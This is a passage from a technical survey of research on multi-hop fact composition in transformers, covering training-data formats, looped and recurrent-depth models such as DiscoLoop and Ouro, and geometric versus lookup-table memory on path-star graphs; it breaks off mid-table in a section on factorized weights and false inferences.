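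Stronger regularization may lead models to do something closer to two lookups. With high weight decay or small initial weights, the vector after "Imagine performer" moved toward the vector for "John Lennon" in the later layers, and two-hop accuracy rose at the same time. The vector did not move this way in ordinary GPT-2 models. The published comparison uses two-dimensional projections of a few examples, so it's suggestive at best.

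### Showing every fact in the second position

Venuto and Venuto kept the composed examples and added a second version of each individual fact. In a two-hop question, "spouse" is the third token, but in the single fact (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono) it's the second. The added version includes a meaningless placeholder token that moves the relation to the third position. These new examples contain no new information and no compositions.

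The main dataset was a small, dense version of the usual random graph, with 200 entities, 20 relations and φ = 12.6. Each entity had 20 facts, for a total of 4,000, of which 5% were OOD. Accuracy on questions that combined two OOD facts stayed near zero with the original data but reached 100% with the added format, again after a long delay.

They then removed one part of the training data at a time:

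- When only the OOD facts appeared in the new format, OOD composition failed.
- When all the ID facts but only some of the OOD facts appeared in it, the model composed OOD facts only partly. In the full graph of 2,000 entities, this partial exposure didn't produce OOD composition at all.
- When they removed the composed examples, the model failed on ID and OOD questions alike.

Moving a fact to the right position is therefore not enough. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the ID facts act as a link. The model sees them both in compositions and in the new format, so training may lead it to process both uses in the same way. The OOD facts would then benefit because they share the new format. This is plausible, but the only evidence is accuracy scores, which don't measure whether the upper layers now hold the OOD facts. Zhang and colleagues' experiments make it natural to guess that they do.

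In Venuto and Venuto's small graph, a fact could serve as the second hop without appearing in that position during training, as long as it shared a format with facts that did. This also corrects the conclusion Ye and colleagues drew from their deletions, that a model has to see each fact as the second hop of a composed example.

Venuto and Venuto also tested identity examples on this graph. As in the original experiment, they included no composed examples, and the model learned no composition. The difference in complexity may explain this. Lin and colleagues define complexity as the number of final answers a subject can lead to, and tested values up to 9. In the dense graph, each entity starts 400 two-hop chains, which together reach roughly 170 of the 200 entities. If identity examples mainly create direct links, these links would be almost useless when a subject connects to most of the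 graph. The datasets also differ in that an entity in the dense graph can be a subject, a bridge entity or an answer, whereas Lin and colleagues gave each entity a fixed role.

### The same question in natural language

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used English sentences instead of symbols. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, giving each person six attributes, such as birthday and university, plus one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of someone's friend. They divided the people into an exposed group, whose facts could also appear in composed training text, and a held-out group, whose facts appeared only in ordinary biographies. Each person was in the same group as their friend and enemy.

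They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on this text and then fine-tuned them on questions. Without composed text, fine-tuning on single-fact questions gave 97% accuracy on the facts of held-out people but about 1% on two-hop questions. Models with 124 million to 774 million parameters failed to the same degree. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine kinds of additional training text about the exposed group. Some were sentences and others were bare triplets, and the composed ones either named the friend or left the name out. The exposed people in this table are those whose questions did not appear in fine-tuning:

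| Additional text about the exposed group | Exposed people, two-hop | Held-out people, single facts | Held-out people, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triplets | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Composed sentences, friend not named | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Composed sentences, friend named | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Composed triplets, friend not named | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Composed triplets, friend named | 2% | 37% | 2% |
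| Composed triplets, both versions | 69% | 48% | 1% |
| Composed sentences, both versions | 68% | 79% | 1% |
| Composed sentences and triplets, both versions | 76% | 82% | 1% |
| All of these formats | 71% | 80% | 1% |

Composed text that always names the friend doesn't help, probably because the model can read the name instead of recalling it. No format helped for held-out people. The loss of single facts, though large in some rows, can't explain the general result. With 82% accuracy on single facts, a model that combined the facts it could recall should answer around two-thirds of the two-hop questions correctly. A Llama-style model showed the same contrast, scoring up to 78% for exposed people and at most 2% for held-out people.

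Even the 76% might not be composition. The composed text covered all the exposed people, including those whose questions were missing from fine-tuning. A model could have stored "the birthday of Ana's friend" as one more fact about Ana and learned from fine-tuning only how to answer questions about it. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the text created associations with particular people instead of a reusable method. The models got no more than 2% of three-hop questions right in any condition, which fits this suspicion.

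They conclude that exposure to compositions in pretraining is necessary. But all the composed text in the experiment was about exposed people, so the results show only that none of these nine formats carries over to other people. Single facts about the held-out people, written in some other form, might still have the effect that Venuto and Venuto achieved.

### Held-out facts and held-out people

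The two experiments are still hard to reconcile completely. In Karmim and colleagues' data, each person's biography had five paraphrases that gave the facts in different orders, and the style was the same for exposed and held-out people. The exposed people also appeared in compositions. These conditions resemble the ones under which Venuto and Venuto succeeded, yet nothing transferred.

One possible reason is that the symbolic experiments held out individual facts, whereas Karmim and colleagues held out whole people. In the symbolic graphs, a random 5% of facts are OOD, so an entity with one OOD fact usually has many ID facts as well. The model has already used Lennon as a bridge entity in other questions and learned a consistent vector for him, so it only needs to connect that vector to one more fact. A held-out person has never been a bridge entity, so nothing in training has pushed the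 model to form a vector that a second lookup can use. If so, the failure is partly in the first hop, where isolated facts in the symbolic experiments could work only if enough related ID facts supported them.

The format of the training examples is another possible explanation. A placeholder token puts a fact in exactly the position it has in a two-hop question, while a paraphrase only changes the words around it. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by holding out whole entities in the symbolic graph, or by holding out only some facts about each person in the biographies.

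## Transformers that reuse the same layers

An ordinary transformer can't use a fact as the second hop if only its lower layers have learned it. A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, gets around this by running the same block of layers several times. If $f$ is the block and $H^{(0)}$ contains the embeddings of the input tokens, each pass computes

$$H^{(k+1)} = f\big(H^{(k)}\big),$$

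and the model reads its answer from the result of the last pass. A four-layer block that runs twice needs as much computation as an eight-layer transformer but has only half as many layer weights.

Suppose the input is "Imagine", "performer", "spouse". In the first pass, the block looks up the performer of "Imagine" and stores John Lennon in the vector at "performer", while the vector at "spouse" keeps the relation. In the second pass, attention copies John Lennon to the position of "spouse", and the block looks up his spouse. Both passes use the same weights, so the model needs to store the fact (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono) only once.

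### Composing facts seen only in isolation

Wang and colleagues achieved OOD composition at φ = 12.6 with a looped transformer, which shared layers across two passes. Kohli and colleagues studied the effect in more detail in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, using a graph of the same size with φ = 7.2. They trained a four-layer block with one, two, four or eight passes.

With one pass, the model is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it failed completely on questions that combined two OOD facts. Two passes were enough for it to start composing them. OOD accuracy levelled off after about 7,000 epochs (runs through the training data) with two passes and after about 2,000 with four. The four-pass model also took fewer hours to train, even though each step took more computation. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which matches the two-pass model in computation and has twice the layer weights,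 never composed OOD facts.

The four-pass model first fitted its training data, then generalized to new combinations of ID facts, and began to compose OOD facts only once its ID accuracy was nearly perfect. This delay probably occurs because the model takes a long time to learn to pass on the bridge entity in a form that works for every fact. As with He and colleagues' models, a missing copy of the facts can't explain it.

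Kohli and colleagues found a second weakness in the eight-layer transformer. On OOD questions, the bridge entity became readable only from layer 7, too late for another lookup, whereas Wang and colleagues had found it at layer 5. Looping helps in either case because the next pass starts again at the first layer, with all the stored facts available.

### More hops than in training

If each pass can continue where the previous one stopped, extra passes at test time might let the model answer questions with more hops than any in training. Kohli and colleagues tested this on a graph with 200 entities and 10 relations. Their training curriculum added three-hop questions once the model got 95% of new two-hop questions right, then four-hop questions, and so on.

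In this graph, each relation is a permutation, so no two entities lead to the same one by the same relation. The researchers introduced this rule after finding a problem with an earlier dataset. Models trained on it with up to 40 hops had seemed to handle 80, but activation patching showed that their answers depended mostly on the last few relations. In an ordinary random graph, paths from different starting points merge, so a model can often predict the end of a long chain without using its starting point.

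More passes in training allowed the models to learn longer chains. With the same number of passes at test time, they failed on chains longer than those in training, but additional passes immediately extended their range. This worked only for models trained with more than four passes. The first two rows below come from the full curriculum, and in the other three all models trained on up to 12 hops:

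| Passes in training | Longest chain in training | Longest chain with extra passes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |
| 6 | 12 hops | 14 hops |
| 8 | 12 hops | 19 hops |
| Varied between 2 and 8 | 12 hops | 19 hops |

Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models with the same computation, and did not extend to longer ones.

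The model with a varied number of passes needed over 1.3 million training steps to master four hops, but then reached 19 hops with very few more. This suggests that the hard part is finding a procedure the model can reuse.

A model with eight passes learned 16 hops, an average of two per pass, so the procedure is probably not one lookup per pass. The model may do two lookups within the block's four layers, which would require storing some facts in more than one layer. It could also merge neighbouring relations before applying them to an entity. That would be feasible here, because a permutation of 200 entities takes only about 1,250 bits to describe, but not with the number of entities in a real language model.

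The gains from extra passes eventually stop. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the right answer's score exceeded the highest score of any wrong answer. This margin grew over the first passes, peaked, and then shrank, a problem called overthinking. The peak was lower for longer chains, leaving less room for error. Varying the number of passes in training slowed the decline, but even then, going beyond 15 passes did not improve results further.

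### A readable bridge entity in the wrong form

The block is designed for token embeddings, but in the second pass its input is the first pass's output vector. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined this handoff. They used two graphs with the same 50 relations but different entities, 500 in each. The training data contained all 5,000 single facts from each graph, but its 10,000 two-hop questions came only from the first. The OOD test therefore held out whole entities, as Karmim and colleagues did with people in their biographies.

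A looped transformer with two passes fitted all the training data but answered only 71.1% of new ID questions and 8.3% of OOD questions. At "performer", the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost exactly 1 in both graphs, so the first pass did not cause the errors. But the cosine similarity between the vector at that position and the bridge entity's embedding was only 0.33 for ID questions and 0.27 for OOD questions.

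These two findings are compatible because the right entity only has to score highest under the lens. A cosine of 0.3 means that about 9% of the vector's squared length lies in the direction of the embedding, about the same share as for the recalled vector in the earlier example of a nearly full associative memory. The cosine is this low even though the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

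Fu and colleagues then changed the vector $h$ at "performer" between the two passes, without any further training. They mixed in the normalized embedding $\hat e$ of whichever token the lens ranked highest:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\hat e .$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At around $\alpha = 0.5$, both ID and OOD accuracy approached 100%. The model had evidently already learned the facts and the second lookup, and its errors came from the form of the bridge entity. This is strong evidence that composition needs matched codes or a clean-up step, but the embedding supplies both, so we can't tell which was missing.

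The same mismatch could help explain why the models with shared layers in He and colleagues' study couldn't use new facts as the second hop, and why composition never extended to the held-out people in Karmim and colleagues' study.

Kohli and colleagues got looped models to compose OOD facts without any such correction. Fu and colleagues point to their own stricter test, which used a separate graph instead of a random 5% of facts. But they also used a lower ratio of composed to atomic facts (φ = 2 instead of 7.2) and trained their model on far fewer examples, about 60 million in total, whereas Kohli and colleagues' two-pass model needed about 2.2 billion. With more training, an ordinary looped model might have corrected part of the mismatch by itself.

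### Feeding the embedding back

Fu and colleagues built the correction into the architecture. After each pass except the last, DiscoLoop adds a cleaned-up version of every vector to the vector itself:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\text{RMSNorm}\big(\Phi(h)\big), \qquad \Phi(h)=\sum_v p_v(h)\,w_v .$$

Here $w_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, $p_v(h)$ is the probability that the logit lens gives it, and RMSNorm rescales the result to a standard size. If the lens gives John Lennon a probability of 1, $\Phi(h)$ is his embedding. Averaging over tokens instead of choosing one lets gradients flow through the step, so the model can learn with it in place. The strength $\alpha$ can be fixed or learned.

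$\Phi$ has the same form as the clean-up memory $P\,\sigma(Mq)$, with the token embeddings as both the keys and the stored items. The model already has these embeddings, so it needs no separate table for the clean-up. The step resembles a chain of thought, but the model writes nothing down and keeps the original vector as well.

Fu and colleagues compared DiscoLoop with an ordinary looped transformer and with a non-looped one that had the same computation and two or three times as many layer weights. The accuracies were roughly:

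| Test | Non-looped | Looped | DiscoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, two hops, ID | under 20% | 70% | near 100% |
| Symbols, two hops, OOD | 0% | under 10% | near 100% |
| Symbols, three hops, OOD | near 0% | near 0% | 65% |
| English sentences, two hops, OOD | 0% | low | 95% |

The three-hop result comes from a separate run that trained on both two-hop and three-hop questions. It suggests that small mismatches at each handoff add up over a chain.

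The experiments also show when the models stop memorizing. Early in training, both looped models could answer the two-hop training questions after a single pass, which means they had memorized the answers. Later, this single-pass accuracy collapsed just as accuracy on new questions jumped. The collapse was earlier and sharper in DiscoLoop.

The method feeds back embeddings of single tokens, which suits a dataset in which each entity is one symbol. It may not work as well with real names, which often consist of several tokens.

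### Looped language models

Ouro is a family of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained them on 7.7 trillion tokens, running the layers four times per forward pass for most of that training (*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, 2025). They also ran smaller controlled experiments to test whether loops help a model store facts or use them.

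Loops did not help models store more facts. Models of 1 to 40 million parameters learned about 2 bits of biographical facts per parameter with either one pass or four. To test how well models use facts, Zhu and colleagues trained a six-layer block with one, two or four passes on the three-hop task from Yao and colleagues. With the same number of parameters, models that made more passes learned the task from fewer questions. The paper also reports that looped models had an advantage over a 24-layer transformer with equal computation.

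Their clearest results at equal computation come from nested arithmetic modulo 23, where the stored knowledge is a small set of rules. On the longest expressions, a three-layer block scored 92% with four passes and 11% with one, while an ordinary 12-layer transformer scored 35%. But a six-layer block with two passes did no better than the 12-layer model on the longest expressions and slightly worse on shorter ones.

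At equal computation, a looped model has fewer parameters and should therefore store fewer facts. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models that loop only their middle layers. With two, four and eight passes through those layers, the models have about 61%, 41% and 31% of the parameters of a non-looped model. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that on basic reasoning tasks, adding depth through loops raised accuracy 1.19 times as much as adding it through new layers. According to Kohli and colleagues' summary of that work, the looped models were worse at memorization. For facts that a model has to compose, the loss may be smaller than it looks, because an ordinary transformer uses part of its larger capacity to store second copies of those facts.

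On standard benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter model is comparable to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and its 2.6-billion-parameter model to models of up to 8 billion. The Ouro models use less memory but not less computation per token, because four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion. The models also trained on different data. Most of these benchmarks test general knowledge, mathematics or coding, so they provide little evidence about chaining stored facts without written steps.

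The most direct evidence on that is still weak. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) examined how later passes redirect retrieval in Ouro, mainly using questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?", where the prompt supplies the facts. On natural two-hop questions, the effect was weaker in the larger model and absent in the smaller one.

There is also little evidence yet that DiscoLoop's correction matters at this scale. Fu and colleagues pretrained models of 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, using Ouro's architecture with four passes. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven benchmarks, against 49.3 for the ordinary looped model and 49.8 for a third model that fed back only embeddings, without the continuous vectors. The differences are small, and none of the benchmarks isolates multi-hop recall. Zhang and Chen's result is another reason for doubt, since their looped models learned to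 compose through ordinary next-token training but then became worse at it because of the same training.

### What the extra passes cost

Each additional pass takes as much computation as the first, so with a fixed amount of training computation, more passes leave less for data. The equal-compute experiments in *Parcae* (2026) therefore reduce the number of training tokens in proportion as the number of passes grows. Looped models can also need more memory when they generate text, because attention uses stored vectors from earlier tokens and each pass produces its own set. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro needs the sets from all four passes while it reads the prompt. During generation, it can keep only the last set, with almost no loss on grade-school mathematics and a loss of two percentage points on a harder test.

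Looped models are also less stable to train. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight passes, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so they reduced the number to four. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) identifies the same oscillation, along with residual-stream vectors that grow out of control.

*Loop-μP* (2026) measured this growth at the start of training. To keep the vectors at a normal size, a model that repeats its layers $N$ times must multiply each layer's contribution by $1/N$, while a model with $N$ times as many separate layers can use the larger factor $1/\sqrt{N}$. This is likely because repeated layers push a vector in similar directions each time, while the contributions of separate random layers partly cancel out.

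Kohli and colleagues dealt with the instability by setting some initial weights to zero, so that the block at first leaves its input unchanged. With the usual random initialization, five runs of the same five-pass model responded differently to extra passes at test time. One did not improve, one improved without later getting worse, and three improved by varying amounts but then got worse from overthinking.

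Someone also has to choose the number of passes, because too few leave a chain unfinished and too many can spoil an answer that was already right. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the smaller Ouro model scored 41% after one pass, 60% after two and 67% after four, but 64% after eight. A version of the larger model trained to write out its reasoning dropped much further on a test of olympiad problems, from 76% after four passes to 39% after eight. Going from four passes to eight did not help Ouro on these tests, whereas extra passes let Kohli and colleagues' small models follow longer chains.

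A model can also set its own number of passes. Kohli and colleagues stopped the model once its prediction was nearly stable and its confidence was high. Using stability alone often stopped the model too early, while its prediction was still uncertain. Zhu and colleagues trained a small component to estimate whether another pass would reduce the loss. With it, Ouro averaged 2.5 passes on MMLU and scored about 66%, close to its score with all four passes.

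## Path-finding over a memorized graph and the case for geometric storage

Most of the models discussed so far answer multi-hop questions with one lookup after another, either in successive layers or in successive passes through the same layers. A model could skip these steps if its entity vectors already reflected how the entities are connected, including entities several facts apart. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that models often store facts this way. Their main evidence is that transformers learn a task that looks almost impossible for a lookup table.

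### Finding a path through a stored graph

If we treat every entity as a node and every fact as an edge between two nodes, a set of facts forms a graph. In a path-star graph, several paths of equal length start at a shared root and never meet again:

```
       .-- A1 -- A2 -- A3
       |
Root --+-- B1 -- B2 -- B3
       |
       '-- C1 -- C2 -- C3
```

The model receives a leaf, the node at the end of a path, and has to write out the path from the root. For B3, the answer is Root, B1, B2, B3. The hard part is naming B1, because the model has to choose among all the paths from the root and the only clue is the leaf. Every later node follows from the one before it.

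Bachmann and Nagarajan designed this task in 2024 to defeat models that learn by next-token prediction. In their version, each prompt lists all the edges of a new graph. These models choose a path at random, even when the graph has only two paths of five nodes. During training they are given the correct earlier nodes of the answer, so they quickly learn to find each next node in the prompt. The later nodes then stop helping them learn to choose the first one. Other training methods avoid this problem. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy for diffusion models, which don't have to write from left to right. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), transformers trained to predict more than one token at a time trace the path backward from its end.

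Noroozizadeh and colleagues kept next-token prediction but moved the graph from the prompt into the weights. All their examples came from one large, fixed graph. The training data contained every edge as a two-token sequence in both directions, such as "B1 B2" and "B2 B1", and complete path examples for 75% of the leaves. The test used the remaining leaves. The model had seen every edge of the test paths, but only in isolation, so these edges would count as OOD facts in the grokking experiments.

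The main model was a 12-layer transformer that used 384-dimensional vectors and the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The paper reports accuracies as high as 100% on unseen paths, in graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes and on paths of 6 to 10 hops. In a graph with 10,000 paths, a random guess at the first node would be right 0.01% of the time. Mamba, an architecture without attention, also learned the task.

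The models learned to name the first node even when the loss on the path examples covered only that node, so they can't have depended on the later nodes for guidance. When the loss covered the whole path, they learned its nodes in no particular order. If they had been working back from the leaf, we would expect them to learn the nodes closest to the leaf first, as models do when the graph is in the prompt and they have to predict the whole path at once.

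### Why a lookup table should fail

With a lookup table, the model would have to step back from B3 to B2 and then to B1. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe this as $\ell$ nested lookups for a path of length $\ell$. But they formally define $\ell$ to include the root, so the first node after the root is four steps back from the leaf for $\ell = 6$ and eight for $\ell = 10$.

The grokking experiments suggest that an ordinary transformer shouldn't manage even two such steps on the test paths, because it can't use isolated facts as later hops. The task also lacks the features that made long chains easier to learn elsewhere. All paths have the same length, so there is no curriculum of shorter chains. The test paths share no edges with the training paths, and in the first-node version the loss doesn't include any intermediate node.

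When the loss covers only the final answer, a model that gets three of four lookups right still ends up at the wrong node, and its loss is about as high as if it had guessed. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no information about which weight changes would help. Since the number of possible chains of operations grows exponentially with their length, Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect learning time to grow exponentially too.

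This intuition has not been proved for the paper's task. Most hardness proofs show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn. Newer proofs show that a single fixed function, the parity of all the input bits, is hard to learn, and they imply the same for composing facts given in a prompt. The paper leaves open whether a similar proof exists for composing facts stored in the weights.

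The exponential estimate may also be too pessimistic for this graph. Yao and colleagues traced the difficulty of long chains to the number of possible combinations of relations, but here the model repeats one operation, moving back one node. If it could reuse that operation, it wouldn't have to search through many different chains. An ordinary transformer would still have to learn the operation separately in several layers, so the estimate is more convincing for ordinary transformers than for looped ones.

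The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the token embeddings and trained only the rest of the transformer. This model failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data. It could still have arranged the nodes usefully in a later layer, or learned to chain lookups, but evidently it did neither. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that composing facts is hard with a lookup memory.

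Freezing the embeddings prevents the model from arranging them usefully. For a graph of 50,000 nodes, it also stops almost half of the model from learning, since the embeddings contain about 19 million numbers and the 12 layers contain about 21 million weights. The failure is probably not due to a lack of storage, because at 2 bits per weight the layers could hold the edges many times over. But the frozen model might be harder to train for other reasons.

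### Two ways to store the same edges

Let $f(u)[v]$ be the score that a model gives to node $v$ as the continuation of node $u$, and let $\Phi(u)$ be the embedding of $u$. In an associative memory,

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v), \qquad W=\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\Phi(u)\,\Phi(v)^\top ,$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. This is the earlier linear memory with the same random codes for input and output, so the score is high only if $u$ and $v$ share an edge. Theoretical work still builds on it, for example *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), which combines such memories with trainable attention.

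In the simplest form of geometric memory, there is no matrix between the embeddings:

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v).$$

The embeddings now have to reflect the graph. The score measures how close two nodes are over several hops, even if they never appeared together in training. If the vectors of all the nodes on a path point in a similar direction, the model can find the first node in one step by picking the root's neighbour whose vector best matches the leaf's.

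The trained models had embeddings of this kind. On average, a leaf's embedding was more similar to the embedding of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths.

A small calculation shows how such embeddings can come from the edges alone. The adjacency matrix $A$ of a graph has a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. We can write it as a sum over its eigenvectors $q_i$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

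$$A=\sum_i \lambda_i\, q_i q_i^\top .$$

The graph in the drawing has ten nodes and therefore ten eigenvectors. The largest eigenvalue is 2.07, and its eigenvector has its highest value at the root and falls toward the leaves. The next two eigenvalues are both 1.41. Their eigenvectors are 0 at the root and never change sign along a path, so together they distinguish the three paths. If we keep only these three terms, each node has an embedding with three coordinates, $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ times its value in each eigenvector. The scores for B3 are then:

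| | B2 | B1 | Root | A1 or C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency matrix | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top three eigenvectors | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

No edge connects B3 to B1, and the adjacency matrix gives B1 the same score as A1 and C1. With three eigenvectors, B1 clearly scores higher than the other two, so the model could output the right first node without visiting B2.

The top eigenvectors contain this information because they dominate longer walks through the graph. The entries of $A^k$ count the $k$-step walks between each pair of nodes, and its eigenvalues are $\lambda_i^k$. At $k = 4$, the eigenvalue 1.41 becomes 4, while the next positive one, 0.83, becomes 0.49. Dropping the smaller terms removes detail about individual edges and leaves the large-scale structure.

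But geometric storage is less precise. The score for the real edge between B3 and B2 fell from 1 to 0.39, not far above the score for B1. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accordingly describe retrieval from a geometric memory as approximate.

They also use a wider definition that includes models whose scores don't show multi-hop closeness, as long as a probe could recover that closeness from the embeddings. This definition covers more of what transformers learn, but a model may not use the information that a probe can find.

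### Why training produces this arrangement

Both memories can fit the edges perfectly, so the training loss alone does not obviously favor either. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider four explanations for the geometry and reject the simple form of each.

The same arrangement appeared in models trained on edges alone, so path examples aren't needed to teach a model to encode long-range connections. The researchers then fine-tuned one of these models to name the first node, and it reached high accuracy on unseen paths. Further fine-tuning soon reduced that accuracy, a common problem when fine-tuning interferes with stored facts. Even so, the edges alone must have produced an arrangement that the model could use.

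The large models have ample capacity for a lookup table, so a lack of room would not explain why they develop a geometry instead. For small graphs, the researchers tested this directly by training networks with one layer between the embedding and the unembedding on a path-star graph with four paths, a 4×4 grid, a cycle of 15 nodes and an irregular graph. With frozen random embeddings, the networks memorized every edge using the middle layer, but with trainable embeddings and otherwise the same setup, they developed a geometry. On the cycle, this happened even with vectors of 512 numbers and no weight decay or dropout.

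A lookup table is also no harder to find than a geometry. With frozen embeddings and a wide enough network, gradient descent memorized the small graphs in two steps, because the first gradient points roughly toward the sum over edges that defines $W$. A geometry took 100 to 200 steps to form. The comparison isn't quite even, since the lookup result used a learning rate of 0.1, at which no geometry formed. But the order fits the grokking experiments, in which models memorized first and reorganized their representations later.

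The geometry isn't a shorter description of the data than a lookup table, which counts against the last explanation, that the geometry is simpler. A lookup table needs about $\log_2|V|$ bits for each edge, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes. For 10,000 paths with $\ell = 6$, this is about 0.8 million bits, or 1.6 million if the table stores both directions. The paper's estimate for a compact geometric arrangement is about 1.7 million bits, from the formula $|V|\log_2 d\,\log_2\ell$, where $d$ is the number of paths. The geometry saves no bits because the graph has about as many edges as nodes and no edge follows from the others.

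Comparing the size of the weights gives a similar result. With a fixed margin between right and wrong answers, the lookup matrix needs a norm of at most $\sqrt{|E|}$, or $\sqrt{2|E|}$ for both directions, while the geometric embeddings need at least $\sqrt{|V|}$. This comparison treats the embeddings of the lookup memory as fixed and doesn't count their size. In a model that trains them too, the lookup solution may need a larger norm than estimated here.

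Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the unexplained preference the memorization puzzle. In their experiments, the outcome depends heavily on the training setup. The wide network on the 15-node cycle learned a geometry without regularization when its initial embeddings were small. With initial embeddings 50 times as large and a low learning rate, it learned a pure lookup table instead. A much higher learning rate or strong weight decay restored the geometry, as did dropout combined with a somewhat higher learning rate. Optimization therefore matters, even if the geometry isn't the easiest solution to find. They acknowledge that a subtler measure of complexity might still explain the preference.

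### How closeness emerges in a simpler model

To find out where the geometry comes from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a model with no layer between embedding and unembedding. It resembles Node2Vec, an older method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors. The model always scores a pair of nodes $u$ and $v$ by the dot product of their embeddings, $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$, so it can't use the usual kind of lookup table.

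Let $V$ be the matrix whose rows are the embeddings. With learning rate $\eta$, each training step changes it by

$$\Delta V=\eta\, C V, \qquad C=(D^{-1}A-P)+(D^{-1}A-P)^\top .$$

$D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of neighbours of each node, so $D^{-1}A$ contains the correct probabilities for the next node. $P$ contains the model's predictions. If the initial embeddings are random and large enough, each node's vector matches itself far better than any other, so $P$ is close to the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of $C$ are then negative or close to zero.

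Each step multiplies the part of $V$ along an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ by $1+\eta\mu$. On a cycle of 15 nodes, the smoothest patterns rise and fall once around the circle and have $\mu=-0.17$. The patterns that alternate most between neighbours have $\mu=-3.96$. At a learning rate of $\eta=0.01$, if $C$ stayed constant, 100 steps would shrink the smooth patterns by 16% and the alternating ones by 98%.

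As the embeddings become more alike, however, the model's predictions spread over more nodes and the eigenvalues of $C$ rise toward zero. The eigenvalues of the smooth patterns reach zero first, so these patterns stop shrinking while the others continue to fade. Eventually only the two smoothest patterns remain, and together they place the nodes on a circle. This happens even with 100 dimensions, so a lack of space doesn't explain the low-dimensional arrangement.

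The argument is partly empirical because it relies on the eigenvectors staying the same throughout training, which the researchers observed on small graphs but did not prove. They also note that very long training could eventually give every node the same vector. Studying a model that can't form an ordinary lookup table can't explain why a transformer would store facts geometrically instead. Transformer embeddings have a similar but less orderly arrangement, and the researchers conjecture that transformers combine both kinds of memory.

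### Identity examples as self-edges

A purely geometric memory can fail at simple recall. In the ten-node example, the top three eigenvectors give B2 a score of 0.60 with itself, 0.53 with B1 and 0.39 with B3. A query for a neighbour of B2 would therefore return B2 itself.

Models with a middle layer, or with separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, can correct this by also using the negative eigenvalues of $A$. The eigenvectors of the most negative ones alternate in sign along a path. Adding them lowers each node's score with itself, but it also places neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this pattern zigzagging. It still reflects the graph, but it obscures the simple relation between closeness in the embedding and distance in the graph.

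Zigzagging becomes unnecessary if the training data include self-edges, such as "B2 B2", because a high score for the node itself is then correct. A self-edge on every node raises all eigenvalues of $A$ by 1. In the example, the largest and smallest eigenvalues change from 2.07 and −2.07 to 3.07 and −1.07, so the smooth patterns outweigh the alternating ones. Adding self-edges to the 15-node cycle largely removed the zigzags from the trained network.

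The examples in an identity bridge, such as "John Lennon" → "John Lennon", are self-edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this is why identity statements improve two-hop reasoning. Their suggestion fits well with Lin and colleagues' analysis, in which identity examples link "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono. But the test with self-edges measured their effect only on the embeddings, not on two-hop accuracy. The suggestion also doesn't explain why identity examples failed to produce composition in Venuto and Venuto's dense graph.

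### Factorized weights and false inferences

A memory that links entities through shared connections will also link some that are unrelated. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied both effects in *Generalization or Hallucination?*. Suppose the training data include people who live in Paris and speak French, but for a new person, Raul, include only the fact that he lives in Paris. Many models will then infer that Raul speaks French. In graph terms, Raul connects to Paris, Paris to its other residents, and those residents to French.

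Huang and colleagues reproduced this in a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP. An attention layer has key and query matrices, which determine which tokens it attends to, and value and output matrices, which determine what it passes on. A model with separate value and output matrices answered correctly for the new people. A second model, which merged these into a single matrix, fitted the training data equally well but learned nothing about the missing facts. Both models merge the key and query matrices, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues are mistaken when they say the result depends on keeping those two separate.

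The two models can represent exactly the same functions, so the difference must come from training. With a single matrix, gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. With two separate matrices, it tends toward a small nuclear norm for their product. A simplified example shows why this matters:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
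|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | $x$ |

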